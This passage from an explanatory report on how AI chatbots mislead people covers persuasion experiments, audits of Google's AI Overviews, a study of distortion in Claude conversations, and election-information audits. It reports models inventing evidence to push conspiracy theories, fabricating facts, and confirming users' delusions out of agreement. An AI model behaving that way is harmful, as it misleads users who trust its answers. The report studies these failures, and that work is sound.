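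The instruction would probably help less in an ordinary chatbot than it did here. The researchers added it and removed the permission to invent evidence at the same time, so they compared a model that was allowed to lie with one that wasn't. Companies don't normally give their chatbots that permission. In 2023, Microsoft instructed Bing not to add facts of its own, and Bing still made up figures about Gap's finances.

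The instruction's effect also depends on how much information the model has about the topic. Much has been written about chemtrails and the moon landing, and GPT-4o could evidently distinguish many of the true claims from the false ones when instructed to. It has much less information about an invented lab test. A one-line caution did help with Mount Sinai's fake medical details, so such instructions are worth including, but the models still failed often.

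### Newer models and what people would post

The fourth study tested four newer models on 1,272 people. The researchers left each company's safety settings in place but again allowed the models to invent evidence. The table shows the results from all four studies when researchers told the models to argue for the theory.

| Model | Change in belief | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% |
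| GPT-4o | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 followed the instruction to argue for a conspiracy theory in 21.4% of conversations, argued against the theory in 62.5%, and refused in 15.6%. As a result, people who were supposed to hear the case for a theory ended up believing it less. GPT-5.2 was much harder to misuse in this way than OpenAI's older GPT-4o, though the researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed.

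Claude, Grok and Gemini raised belief more than GPT-4o had. They also wrote about twice as much per conversation, which may explain some of the difference. Belief rose most with Claude, although it made far fewer false claims than Grok or Gemini. The gap between Claude and Grok could be due to chance, but the results give no sign that making more false claims makes a chatbot more persuasive.

Participants in this study also wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Hearing the case against the theory reduced the share who would post in support of it by 23.9 percentage points. Hearing the case for it increased that share by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and about 4 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. People had become more inclined to believe the theory, but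 not much more willing to support it publicly. Costello and colleagues suggest that this may be because sharing something false can damage a person's reputation.

### More claims, more of them false

Much larger experiments on ordinary political questions help explain why false claims and persuasion go together. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change the opinions of 76,977 British adults on 707 issues. They extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations and used a language model with web search to rate each one's accuracy. On a sample of claims, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

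The researchers tried eight sets of instructions, including ones based on storytelling and on appeals to the listener's moral values. The most effective instructions were to focus on facts and evidence. They moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across all eight sets, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with an opinion shift about 0.3 points larger.

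When told to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. That is roughly nine or ten false claims per conversation instead of about two.

The model was instructed to give high-quality facts, but it apparently produced more claims than it could get right. It probably ran out of well-documented points and continued with statements that only looked like facts. If so, this was the same kind of fabrication that happens when a user asks about a book that doesn't exist.

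The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. This is weak evidence on its own, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But they also found that, among conversations with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were no more persuasive. False statistics seem to persuade people about as well as true ones, and they are easier to come up with.

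Training can also make a chatbot more persuasive but less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but it made accurate claims 12.5 percentage points less often. The two versions were equal in scale and differed only in the later stages of OpenAI's training. Hackenburg and colleagues found a smaller effect when they trained a program to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies. It made two open models 2.3 points more persuasive and their claims 2.2 percentage points less accurate.

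A month later, the researchers contacted some of the people who had talked to GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the original change in opinion remained.

### An assistant that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used questions with correct answers, because political opinions can't be marked right or wrong. An example is whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if it were shrunk to the same size. Participants answered 30 questions with two options each, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. On the first four, the chatbot always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, whether or not the participant was right.

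In the first experiment, participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and they learned from it. On the last question, 95% switched to the chatbot's answer if it had been right four times, but 61% still switched if it had been wrong four times.

In the second experiment, participants didn't see the correct answers, and the chatbot's record made no difference to how many switched (90% and 89%). Participants had felt very unsure about these questions, so the researchers tried again with the question each person had answered correctly with the most confidence. Without feedback, a chatbot that had been wrong every time persuaded 48% of people to abandon their correct answer, and one that had been right every time persuaded 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

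The first two experiments were small, with 123 and 128 participants, and the 89% is 31 people out of 35. All the participants were psychology undergraduates at one American university, and they had no financial reason to get the answers right. The percentages may therefore be quite inaccurate, but the third experiment, with 420 students, again found that people adjusted to a chatbot's record only when they had feedback.

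Conversations persuaded participants much more often than a bare statement of the answer did. Some participants in the third experiment saw only a message stating which answer was correct, with no argument. That message changed 17% of answers on the last question, compared with 42% for a conversation.

People were better at resisting false answers when they felt sure of their original answer. Combining the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that for participants who were 90% confident, the chatbot succeeded about 17 percentage points more often when it argued for the truth than when it argued for a false answer. For those who were 50% confident, the difference was about 1 point. Most people consult a chatbot about things they don't know, so they are closer to the second group.

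### Friendly answers and the decision to check

In one experiment, people found a chatbot's incorrect health information more credible when its style was more conversational. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes the experiment, in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar had 477 people try what they thought was a new AI health assistant. Each person asked it one question and got incorrect information back. In one case, the assistant claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

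Some versions had a small warning icon, and others had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer. The icon alone didn't reduce trust, and the button did so only for people who clicked it. When clicking was optional, nearly half of people clicked, and some of them may already have been suspicious.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found a weaker effect of style. Its 199 participants each got six factual questions, with a chatbot's answer to each already on the screen. Half of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw a neutral chatbot, and others saw one that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" Everyone could search the web, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

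The friendly version didn't significantly change how often people checked the answers or how many questions they got right. But when the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people chose its answer were roughly twice as high if it was friendly. Both results can hold because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could pick another wrong one. The finding about wrong answers is fairly uncertain, since it is one of many comparisons and the effect was not significant across right and wrong answers together.

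Liao and Sundar asked people how credible they found the information, while Yazan and colleagues recorded what people did when a search engine was one click away. The friendly chatbot in the second experiment also wasn't much friendlier than the neutral one. Participants rated their warmth at 5.7 and 4.8 out of 7.

Differences between users mattered more than the chatbot's style. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. Costello and colleagues similarly found that people who trusted AI were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent AI users were harder to persuade.

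Visiting ordinary websites didn't measurably improve accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had picked questions on which websites disagree. People who tended to consult a second AI tool answered more questions correctly. A second chatbot also ended Allan Brooks's belief in his discovery.

Companies mostly rely on general warnings that their chatbots can make mistakes. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on how people deal with AI errors and found that these warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. For example, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, as did linking to sources. Fabricated answers often come with an explanation, and explanations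 without sources could make people rely more on wrong answers as well as right ones.

### When nobody told the chatbot to mislead

A user sees only the chatbot's text, so a false paragraph should be equally convincing whether the model was told to write it or guessed. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues couldn't tell deliberate falsehoods from mistakes. After a chatbot had been wrong four times on purpose, they gave 5.7 out of 7 to the explanation that it had made mistakes and 5.9 to the explanation that it had been instructed to argue for a wrong answer. People who struggle to spot deliberate falsehoods on unfamiliar subjects should therefore struggle to spot accidental ones too.

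The experiment by Yazan and colleagues supports this more directly, because a chatbot had actually produced its wrong answers. The researchers ran GPT-4.1 with web search until it made a mistake, then showed participants that answer with light edits. One question had a false premise. It asked which investment firm had committed $5 billion to a fund for India in 2025, when none had, and the chatbot answered BlackRock.

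Participants who weren't told whether a chatbot's answers were right trusted a consistently wrong chatbot as much as a reliable one. This finding probably also applies to real users, who will seldom find out that a chatbot made up the meaning of a proverb or gave a plausible figure from the wrong year. They have even less chance to notice errors when the chatbot is wrong only occasionally.

These experiments may overstate how much an ordinary chatbot's false claims persuade. Costello and colleagues told their models to argue as confident experts and to persist if the user changed the subject, whereas most fabrications come in a single reply, with no sustained effort to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that reading one 200-word message moved people's opinions by about 7 points, and that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive. An ordinary chatbot may also back down when a user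 objects, although Bing didn't when it argued about what year it was.

However, participants in these experiments usually had some view to defend. They also had some warning, since Costello and colleagues' consent form mentioned that information might be inaccurate, and Jones and colleagues told people that the advisor might be wrong. A patient who asks what "serum neurostatin" measures has no view to defend and no warning. That patient is learning a false fact without any prior belief, rather than moving from 55 to 69 on a belief scale. The closest comparison may be the students who switched nearly nine times in ten on questions they felt unsure about.

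GPT-5.2's good result is weaker evidence about accidental errors. The model was instructed to promote a conspiracy theory and could refuse on that basis. A question about a nonexistent disease contains no request to mislead anyone, so the model has to detect that it lacks the information. In the BBC News test, GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, had no such request to refuse and failed to point out most of the false details.

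The small effect on what people would post may not carry over either. Most people know that a conspiracy theory is controversial and that repeating it could embarrass them. Someone who believes a false definition or a wrong birth date has little reason to hesitate before passing it on.

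## How often deployed chatbots mislead

The persuasion experiments measured how false answers affect readers, but not how often people get them. Estimates of the frequency range from one conversation in 1,300 to nine answers in ten, largely because researchers have measured different things.

An audit measures how often a chatbot fails on a chosen set of questions. The failure rate in real traffic also depends on what people ask, and the number of people misled depends on how many see the false answers and believe them. A chatbot that got 30% of difficult trivia questions wrong and everything else right would have an error rate of 0.03% if one question in a thousand were difficult trivia. If it answered a billion questions a day, it would still give 300,000 wrong answers, though some of the people who got them would notice the errors.

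Anyone can run an audit, but measuring errors in real conversations requires records of them, which usually only the companies have. Counting the people misled requires finding out what they believed afterward.

### AI Overviews on difficult questions

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to measure the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews. Oumi searched for the answers to 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of factual knowledge. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times article, reports that AI Overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3.

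Some of the errors were small. An AI Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in 1986. One of the three pages it cited, a Wikipedia article, contained both years. Another AI Overview stated that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, although it linked to the Hall's list of members, which includes him.

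An AI Overview can also deny something true. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The AI Overview replied that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, even though a Daily Mail headline about his death appeared directly below.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains incorrect answers and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about 3% of their usual result on Google's own corrected version of the test, which is a good answer to the first complaint but not the second. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that OpenAI selected questions that at least one AI model had failed, which makes the test harder than everyday searching. OpenAI also designed the test for models without web access, so a system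 that can look things up has an advantage.

Oumi's procedure also affected the figure. If a search produced no AI Overview, the software retried several times, while an ordinary user would probably have read the links instead. Oumi also left out answers when it couldn't find the passages Google cited. GPT-5 checked only whether the AI Overview answered the question correctly, so an answer could pass even if it contained a mistake elsewhere.

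### Whether the cited pages support the answer

In Oumi's test of AI Overviews, 37% of the correct answers in October linked to pages that didn't support them. The share rose to 56% in February, so the answers became harder to check even as they became more accurate. Only 39% of the February answers were both correct and fully supported.

In their study of trending searches, Xu and colleagues split 7,491 AI Overviews into 98,020 individual claims and had a language model compare each one with the cited pages. The model judged that 11.0% of the claims lacked proper support. For 7.0%, no cited page mentioned the claim. A cited page contradicted another 2.7%. For example, one AI Overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but according to its sources the spacecraft would only loop around it. For the rest of the 11.0%, the cited pages disagreed with one another.

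About 11% of the claims in AI Overviews lacked support, but 58% of the answers contained at least one unsupported claim. An average answer contained about 13 claims, so if the unsupported ones were scattered at random, only about 22% of answers would have none. The actual figure was 41.9%, because unsupported claims tend to cluster in the same answers.

Xu and colleagues consider their 11.0% an upper bound. Their software couldn't read pages on Facebook, YouTube and other social media sites, which AI Overviews often cite. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the answers that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Forecasts on weather pages had also often changed by the time the software read them.

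Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found much weaker support for medical answers. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, and got an AI Overview for 96.4% of them. The public version of HallOumi, Oumi's checking program, found support for 47.1% of the cited statements it could assess. The program was stricter than human checkers, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7%, plus or minus about 12 percentage points. A fifth of all the statements were factual claims with no citation.

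| Study | Questions | What the checker compared | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Each fact with all the pages the answer cited | 89.0% |
| Oumi | Difficult factual questions | Each sentence with the passages Google cited | 67% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Detailed health questions | Each statement with the pages cited for it | 47.1%, or 56.7% corrected |

Health as a subject doesn't explain the gap, since it was the best-supported category in the study of trending searches, at 94.8%, although that figure comes from only 74 AI Overviews. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their questions were harder and their checker stricter. Difficulty probably explains only part of the gap, because support fell just from 52.2% for their simplest questions to 46.3% for their most complex. Their main conclusions also held when they looked only at questions of 44 words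 or fewer.

The strictness of the check probably matters more. Suppose an AI Overview makes a true statement with the wrong link next to it. Agnoli and colleagues would count that statement as unsupported, while Xu and colleagues would accept it if any other page cited in the answer supported it. A sentence with three facts is also more likely to fail than each fact on its own. When people rechecked 100 of the medical statements, they disagreed with HallOumi on 19, and for 16 of those they found support that the program had failed to detect.

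### Unsupported doesn't mean false

None of these percentages measures how many statements are false. An AI Overview can state something true that its sources don't mention. It can also accurately repeat a false claim from a source, as it did with the ranking of hot dog eaters. In the medical study, how well the sources supported an answer had almost no correlation with its accuracy (0.01), and answers with no citations scored about as well as the rest.

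Agnoli and colleagues could measure accuracy separately because doctors had written a marking guide for each HealthBench question, listing what a good answer should include and which errors it should avoid. GPT-4.1 marked the answers. Where the guide included a general check for factual errors, 93.4% of the AI Overviews passed. But for 2,065 questions, the doctors had named specific wrong or potentially harmful claims, and 22.2% of the AI Overviews made at least one of them. One advised checking a patient's blood levels of a drug every two weeks, when the drug could become toxic within days.

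Of the answers that had passed the general check, 28% still made one of the errors that doctors had specified. Asking a grader whether anything in an answer is false evidently misses mistakes that a specific question would catch, which is a reason to distrust low error rates from automated graders that aren't given specific errors to check for. However, the 22.2% applies only to questions where a doctor foresaw a particular mistake, so it is not the error rate for health searches in general. The AI Overviews also did well on emergencies, recommending care with suitable urgency in 94.9% of the cases that called for it.

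### Millions of errors an hour

The Times article used Oumi's 9% error rate and the size of Google's audience to estimate "tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour". Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million.

This calculation assumes that every search produces an AI Overview, but only 13.7% did in the study of trending searches. At that rate, Google would show about 78 million AI Overviews an hour, and about 7 million of them would be wrong.

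*Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives a third figure of up to 225 billion false summaries a year, or about 26 million an hour. With a 9% error rate, this implies 2.5 trillion AI Overviews a year, so whoever calculated it must have assumed that they appear on half of all searches. All three figures depend on the same test of 4,326 questions and differ only in how often AI Overviews are assumed to appear.

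Even 7 million is not an estimate of real errors, because the 13.7% comes from trending searches in the United States, half of them about sports, while the 5 trillion covers every kind of search worldwide. In that study, AI Overviews appeared for 3.4% of two-word searches and 58.1% of searches with six or more words, so the average depends heavily on how long people's searches are.

The 9% doesn't transfer well to ordinary searches either, because it comes from questions that OpenAI chose for their difficulty. Most people search for easier things, but they also misspell names, half-remember the news and look up sayings that don't exist, and SimpleQA doesn't test how AI Overviews handle such searches. The real number could therefore be higher or lower than 7 million.

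Seven million wrong answers an hour is about 5 billion a month. AI Overviews have about 2.5 billion monthly users, so each would see about two wrong answers a month on average. For most people, these might be minor errors, such as the wrong year for a museum, but a few people could get bad advice about a drug.

A wrong answer is less likely to mislead readers who check it. Xu and colleagues cite a randomized experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%, so many readers probably never see a page that could correct the mistake. However, the pages they skip can be wrong too, and The Decoder notes that Oumi didn't test whether people would have been better informed without AI Overviews.

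### What 1.5 million conversations show

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), half of them at Anthropic, analyzed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. A small model first filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on several scales.

One scale measured "reality distortion potential", the risk that a conversation would leave the user with false beliefs. A conversation counted as severe if Claude confirmed a delusion, such as a government plot against the user, or gave fabricated information. This happened in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048%, or about one in 2,100, the researchers found signs that the user had adopted a false belief, which they call *actualized* distortion. Some of these users had ended relationships, sent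 confrontational messages or canceled subscriptions because of the belief.

The researchers looked for adopted beliefs in moderate cases as well as severe ones, so many of the people in the 0.048% may have had a conversation that wasn't rated severe. We therefore can't conclude from these two figures that about 60% of the severe conversations ended in a false belief.

Claude's rate is far below the error rates for AI Overviews mainly because the study counted a much more serious kind of failure. On the study's scale, failing to correct a mistaken statistic was only "mild". GPT-5's answer about Jesse Jackson's son and an AI Overview with the wrong year for a museum would probably not have counted as severe.

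The study also detects flattery better than invention. Sharma and colleagues found that the distortion usually came from Claude agreeing with what the user already believed, and that outright fabrication was rare. That fits the case of Allan Brooks. But a model reading a transcript can more easily detect Claude writing "CONFIRMED" in reply to a theory about government stalkers than an invented lab test or book title, which looks like any other fact.

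The 0.048% is probably too low for another reason, which the researchers acknowledge. They could count a false belief only if the user revealed it in the same conversation, so they would have missed anyone who believed a wrong answer and left without replying.

The ratings were fairly reliable but not exact. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale, where moderate and severe are one level apart.

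A rate per conversation is also hard to convert into a number of people affected. The study would have counted Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT as one conversation, the same as a request for a recipe. The severe conversations may come from many people who had one each, or from fewer people who had several.

The rate also depends on what people use a chatbot for. About 40% of the conversations were about software development. Less than 1% of these had a moderate or severe rating on any of the study's three main scales, which also covered moral judgments and personal decisions. For conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the figure was about 8%. A chatbot that people used mostly for personal conversations could therefore have a much higher overall rate, even if it ran on the same model.

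Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at Claude's rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe ones. This estimate is more informative than the figures for Google because the rate comes from real conversations, but it depends on other chatbots and their users being like Claude and its users.

User ratings probably won't reveal the problem. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average. Such conversations also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but the kinds of people who submit ratings may have changed.

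### Voting questions, which everyone expected

Questions about how to register to vote are among the easiest to predict. Chatbot companies knew the date of the November 2026 US midterm elections, and state governments publish the registration rules. Error rates on voting questions therefore provide a baseline for judging how chatbots handle less predictable ones.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models with web search in June 2026 for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation and extremism. The researchers asked 15 ordinary questions about voting in each of ten states. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% were correct but left out something a voter might need, such as a step that could get their ballot rejected if they skipped it, and 12% were outdated or wrong. Two answers from Meta's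 model gave the wrong date for Election Day.

The chatbots did worse in Spanish, where 55% of answers were accurate and complete and 18% were outdated or wrong. The researchers chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies, so results for the whole country might have been better.

They also asked five leading questions per state based on disputed or false claims, such as those about noncitizens voting. No model endorsed such claims more than 4% of the time in English. The chatbots handled well-known falsehoods better than registration rules. Fact-checkers had presumably already answered many of these claims, as in NPR and NewsGuard's test of foreign propaganda. But when a state changes a deadline, pages with the old date can stay online for years.

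An audit in October came closer to real searches by using the exact wording of Google's autocomplete suggestions, which reflect what people commonly type. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports the results for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Of the answers about how to vote, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate. Fewer than half of those, 5.9% of the total, could have caused someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

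Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that one Claude answer gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, and that OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

The June and October audits agree fairly well, with 12% and 13.9% of answers outdated or wrong. Other election studies got very different results:

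- States United, a nonprofit that works on elections, found that clear factual errors fell to 0% for both ChatGPT and Google's AI between fall 2025 and winter 2026, from 8.2% and 6.9%.
- Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, describes a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides in which chatbots got basic information wrong at rates of up to 48%.
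- A company called Forum AI found that 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Government.

The results differ partly because the studies count different things. Forum AI's 90% includes answers that had no factual errors but had other problems, such as a biased selection of sources. In the study that found no factual errors, ChatGPT still gave incomplete lists of candidates for nearly 90% of questions about races for governor. A voter who sees such a list may conclude that an omitted candidate isn't running, even though every name on the list is right.

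### What a clean test proves

A result of 0% means little without the number of questions. Suppose a chatbot fails on a proportion *p* of all questions, and a tester picks *n* of them at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Statisticians usually treat a chance below 5% as too small to be plausible, so the highest failure rate that fits a clean test is the one for which

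(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

If a chatbot passes *n* independent tests without a mistake, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate *p* is the solution to (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. When *n* is large, the solution is very close to *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. A chatbot that passes 300 tests without a mistake could still fail 1% of the time.

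This *rule of three* makes some good results look less impressive. Amazon's Alexa+ repeated none of the false claims NewsGuard tested it on in 60 responses, but the true rate for such prompts could be as high as 5%. In the June election audit, each model got 50 leading questions in English, so a model with a perfect score could still have had a true failure rate as high as about 6%.

A chatbot that answers 10,000 test questions without a failure could still fail on 0.03% of questions. At that rate, ChatGPT would fail 360,000 times a week if each of its weekly users asked one question. To show that a chatbot fails less than once in a million questions, a company would need to test it on about 3 million questions without a failure.

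Even those 3 million tests would provide no evidence about made-up proverbs if none of the questions contained one.

### One question, several answers

Chatbots' answers also vary randomly, so a single test can show only so much. The Times article noted that Google can give a right answer and a wrong one to the same search seconds apart. If a question gets a false answer 2% of the time, a tester who asks it once will most likely see nothing wrong, but if 10,000 people ask it, about 200 will get a false answer.

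Answers may also differ systematically from person to person, for instance because a chatbot remembers earlier conversations. Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, describes an MIT project studying this for elections, though its researchers think it is too early for firm conclusions about accuracy. An audit that uses a new account for every question can't detect such differences.

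Asking each question once still gives a reasonable average if there are enough questions, but it is a weak basis for ranking chatbots. De la Fuente and colleagues did this in their election audit and warn against treating the differences between models as exact. Each model answered 150 ordinary questions in English, which gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way for a score near 64%. Four of the six models scored between 61% and 66%, too close to rank reliably, while GPT-5.5 was clearly better at 89%.

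### Forecasting rare failures

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) got more information from a small test by estimating the probability that each question would produce a bad answer, rather than recording only whether it did. A question with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a bad answer will almost always pass an ordinary test, but it is still more dangerous than one with a 1 in a billion chance.

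Most of the risk often comes from the few worst questions, and the more questions people ask, the worse the worst one is likely to be. The researchers found that this happens in a fairly regular way. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability of a bad answer for the worst of *n* questions, then approximately

−log *Q*(*n*) = *c* × *n*<sup>−*k*</sup>

where *c* and *k* are constants that they estimate from the ten worst questions in the test.

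For example, suppose the worst of 100 questions has a 1 in 10,000 (10<sup>−4</sup>) chance of a bad answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 (10<sup>−3</sup>) chance. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The formula predicts that it will shrink by a quarter with every further tenfold increase in questions, to 2.25 for 10,000 and about 1.7 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 questions would then have about a 2% chance of a bad answer, even though a test of 1,000 questions would probably have found no bad answers.

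The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. That is useful for deciding whether a problem needs attention, but a forecast of 100 failures a week could still mean 10 or 1,000.

Applying the method to misinformation would take more work. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one particular harmful text directly from the model's probabilities for each token. A chatbot can explain a made-up proverb in countless ways, so a tester would have to collect many answers to each question and judge every one.

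The method also assumes that the test questions come from the same source as the real ones. A company that tests a few hundred questions about invented sayings may be able to forecast how often its chatbot will go wrong on a much larger number of them, but not on other kinds of question.

### Repetition is easier to count than fabrication

Audits are much better at measuring how often chatbots repeat existing falsehoods than how often they invent new ones. NPR and NewsGuard began with false stories already in circulation, so they knew what to look for in each answer. An auditor looking for fabrications has to check every claim, because a new falsehood can appear anywhere in an answer.

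The election audits found some invented details but didn't count them separately. De la Fuente and colleagues put outdated answers in one category and other errors in another, which combined invented deadlines and documents with any other contradiction of the official rules. The SimpleQA tests have the same limitation, since a wrong date could come from a bad web page or from the model.

The closest thing to a fabrication rate for a deployed search product is the 7.0% of claims in AI Overviews that no cited page mentioned. Some of those claims were true, and others may have come from the social media pages that the software couldn't read. Fabrication is more likely when there is little to find, and these searches were for trending subjects, which usually have plenty of coverage.

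Tests with invented terms measure fabrication more directly. The largest, by Jung and Gonen, used models without web search. The published guessing rates for current models come from a general test of factual knowledge. Neither test gives a rate for AI Overviews.

Someone could measure how often Google's answers treat invented things as real by making up several hundred sayings, diseases and book titles, searching for each one several times, and counting the answers that fail. The list would have to stay private, or it would soon become as useless for testing as the badger proverb. The test would give a failure rate only for the chosen questions. Only Google could work out how many people are affected, since only Google knows how often people search for things that don't exist.

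## Search assistants and entertainment chatbots compared

Nobody has comparable error rates for search assistants and entertainment chatbots. An auditor can check whether an AI Overview gives the right voting deadline, but it would make no sense to mark a vampire's account of his childhood as inaccurate. We can still compare how each kind of product misleads people, whom it harms and how courts have responded. The usual pattern is as follows:

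| | Search-integrated assistant | Entertainment-oriented generator |
|---|---|---|
| What users take the output to be | An answer | A story or a companion, though some users believe it |
| Where errors come from | Wrong or unreliable pages, and details the model adds | The character's description and the conversation so far |
| Who sees one error | Anyone who runs a similar search | Usually one user |
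| Length of exposure | Seconds | Minutes to months |
| Who suffers | The reader, or a person or company falsely described | Mostly the user |
| How someone can catch it | By opening the links | By asking someone outside the conversation |

The text of an AI Overview changes from one search to the next, so two people rarely see an error in exactly the same words, though they may see the same accusation. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, heard a case about AI Overviews that falsely linked two publishing companies to subscription scams. According to the companies, searches on January 20, January 26 and February 10, 2026 produced different texts that made similar claims. A searcher might have spent half a minute reading one of them, but the accusations kept appearing for at least three weeks.

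A character's false claims usually reach one person at a time, but a popular character can make the same claim to thousands. Everyone who opened a chat with Emilie, the supposed psychiatrist on Character.AI, got a character with the same description.

Search assistants and entertainment chatbots differ most in the harm to people who never used them. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* describes a lawsuit that Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor, filed in March 2025. Its sales staff had noticed canceled contracts late in 2024. According to the complaint, former customers said they had seen in Google searches that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued Wolf River. If the complaint is right, the company lost business because of an answer other people saw, and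 it found out only because some of them mentioned it.

Entertainment chatbots can also invent things about real people. But fewer people see each invention, and someone who asked for a comic scene with a celebrity is unlikely to cancel a contract because of it.

### Does anyone take fiction for fact?

The argument that entertainment chatbots are safer because nobody takes fiction for fact depends on three assumptions: the product presents its output as fiction, users understand this throughout the conversation, and fiction can't mislead people who know it is fiction.

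Character.AI labels its chatbots' output as fiction, which would be clear even without the labels because the site is full of vampires and cartoon heroes. Meta was much less clear that Big sis Billie was fictional.

Most users probably understand that they are reading fiction, although nobody has measured how many, but Thongbue Wongbandue, the retired chef who set out to meet Billie, did not. Children and people with cognitive impairments are among the most likely to misunderstand, and a false claim can also hurt them more than most people. An average across all users can therefore look reassuring even when the product is dangerous for a small group.

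People can also learn false facts from stories they know are fiction. The psychologist Elizabeth Marsh and her colleagues had people read short stories that contained false statements about the real world, and the readers later gave some of those statements as answers in a general knowledge quiz. Learning from fiction is usually reasonable, since a novelist who sets a book in Lisbon will normally name the right river. It is less reliable with a chatbot playing a doctor, which may invent drug doses as well as patients.

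The argument is much stronger when applied to third parties. A false claim in a private role-play normally stays with the person who requested it, who has some reason to discount it. The argument also fits how most people use these products, since someone who opens an app to flirt with a fictional character usually isn't looking for tax advice. But it does little to address the risk to users who sincerely ask a character whether it is real or has a medical license.

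### Do links make search assistants safer?

The opposite argument is that search assistants are safer because they cite sources. Citations protect readers only if the sources are good, the answer matches them, and readers check.

The sources that AI Overviews cite seem to be fairly good. Xu and colleagues found them more credible than the websites on the ordinary first page of results, although an earlier study had found the reverse. The newer study used a finer scale of credibility and a more varied set of searches. Nearly 30% of the cited sites didn't appear on the first page.

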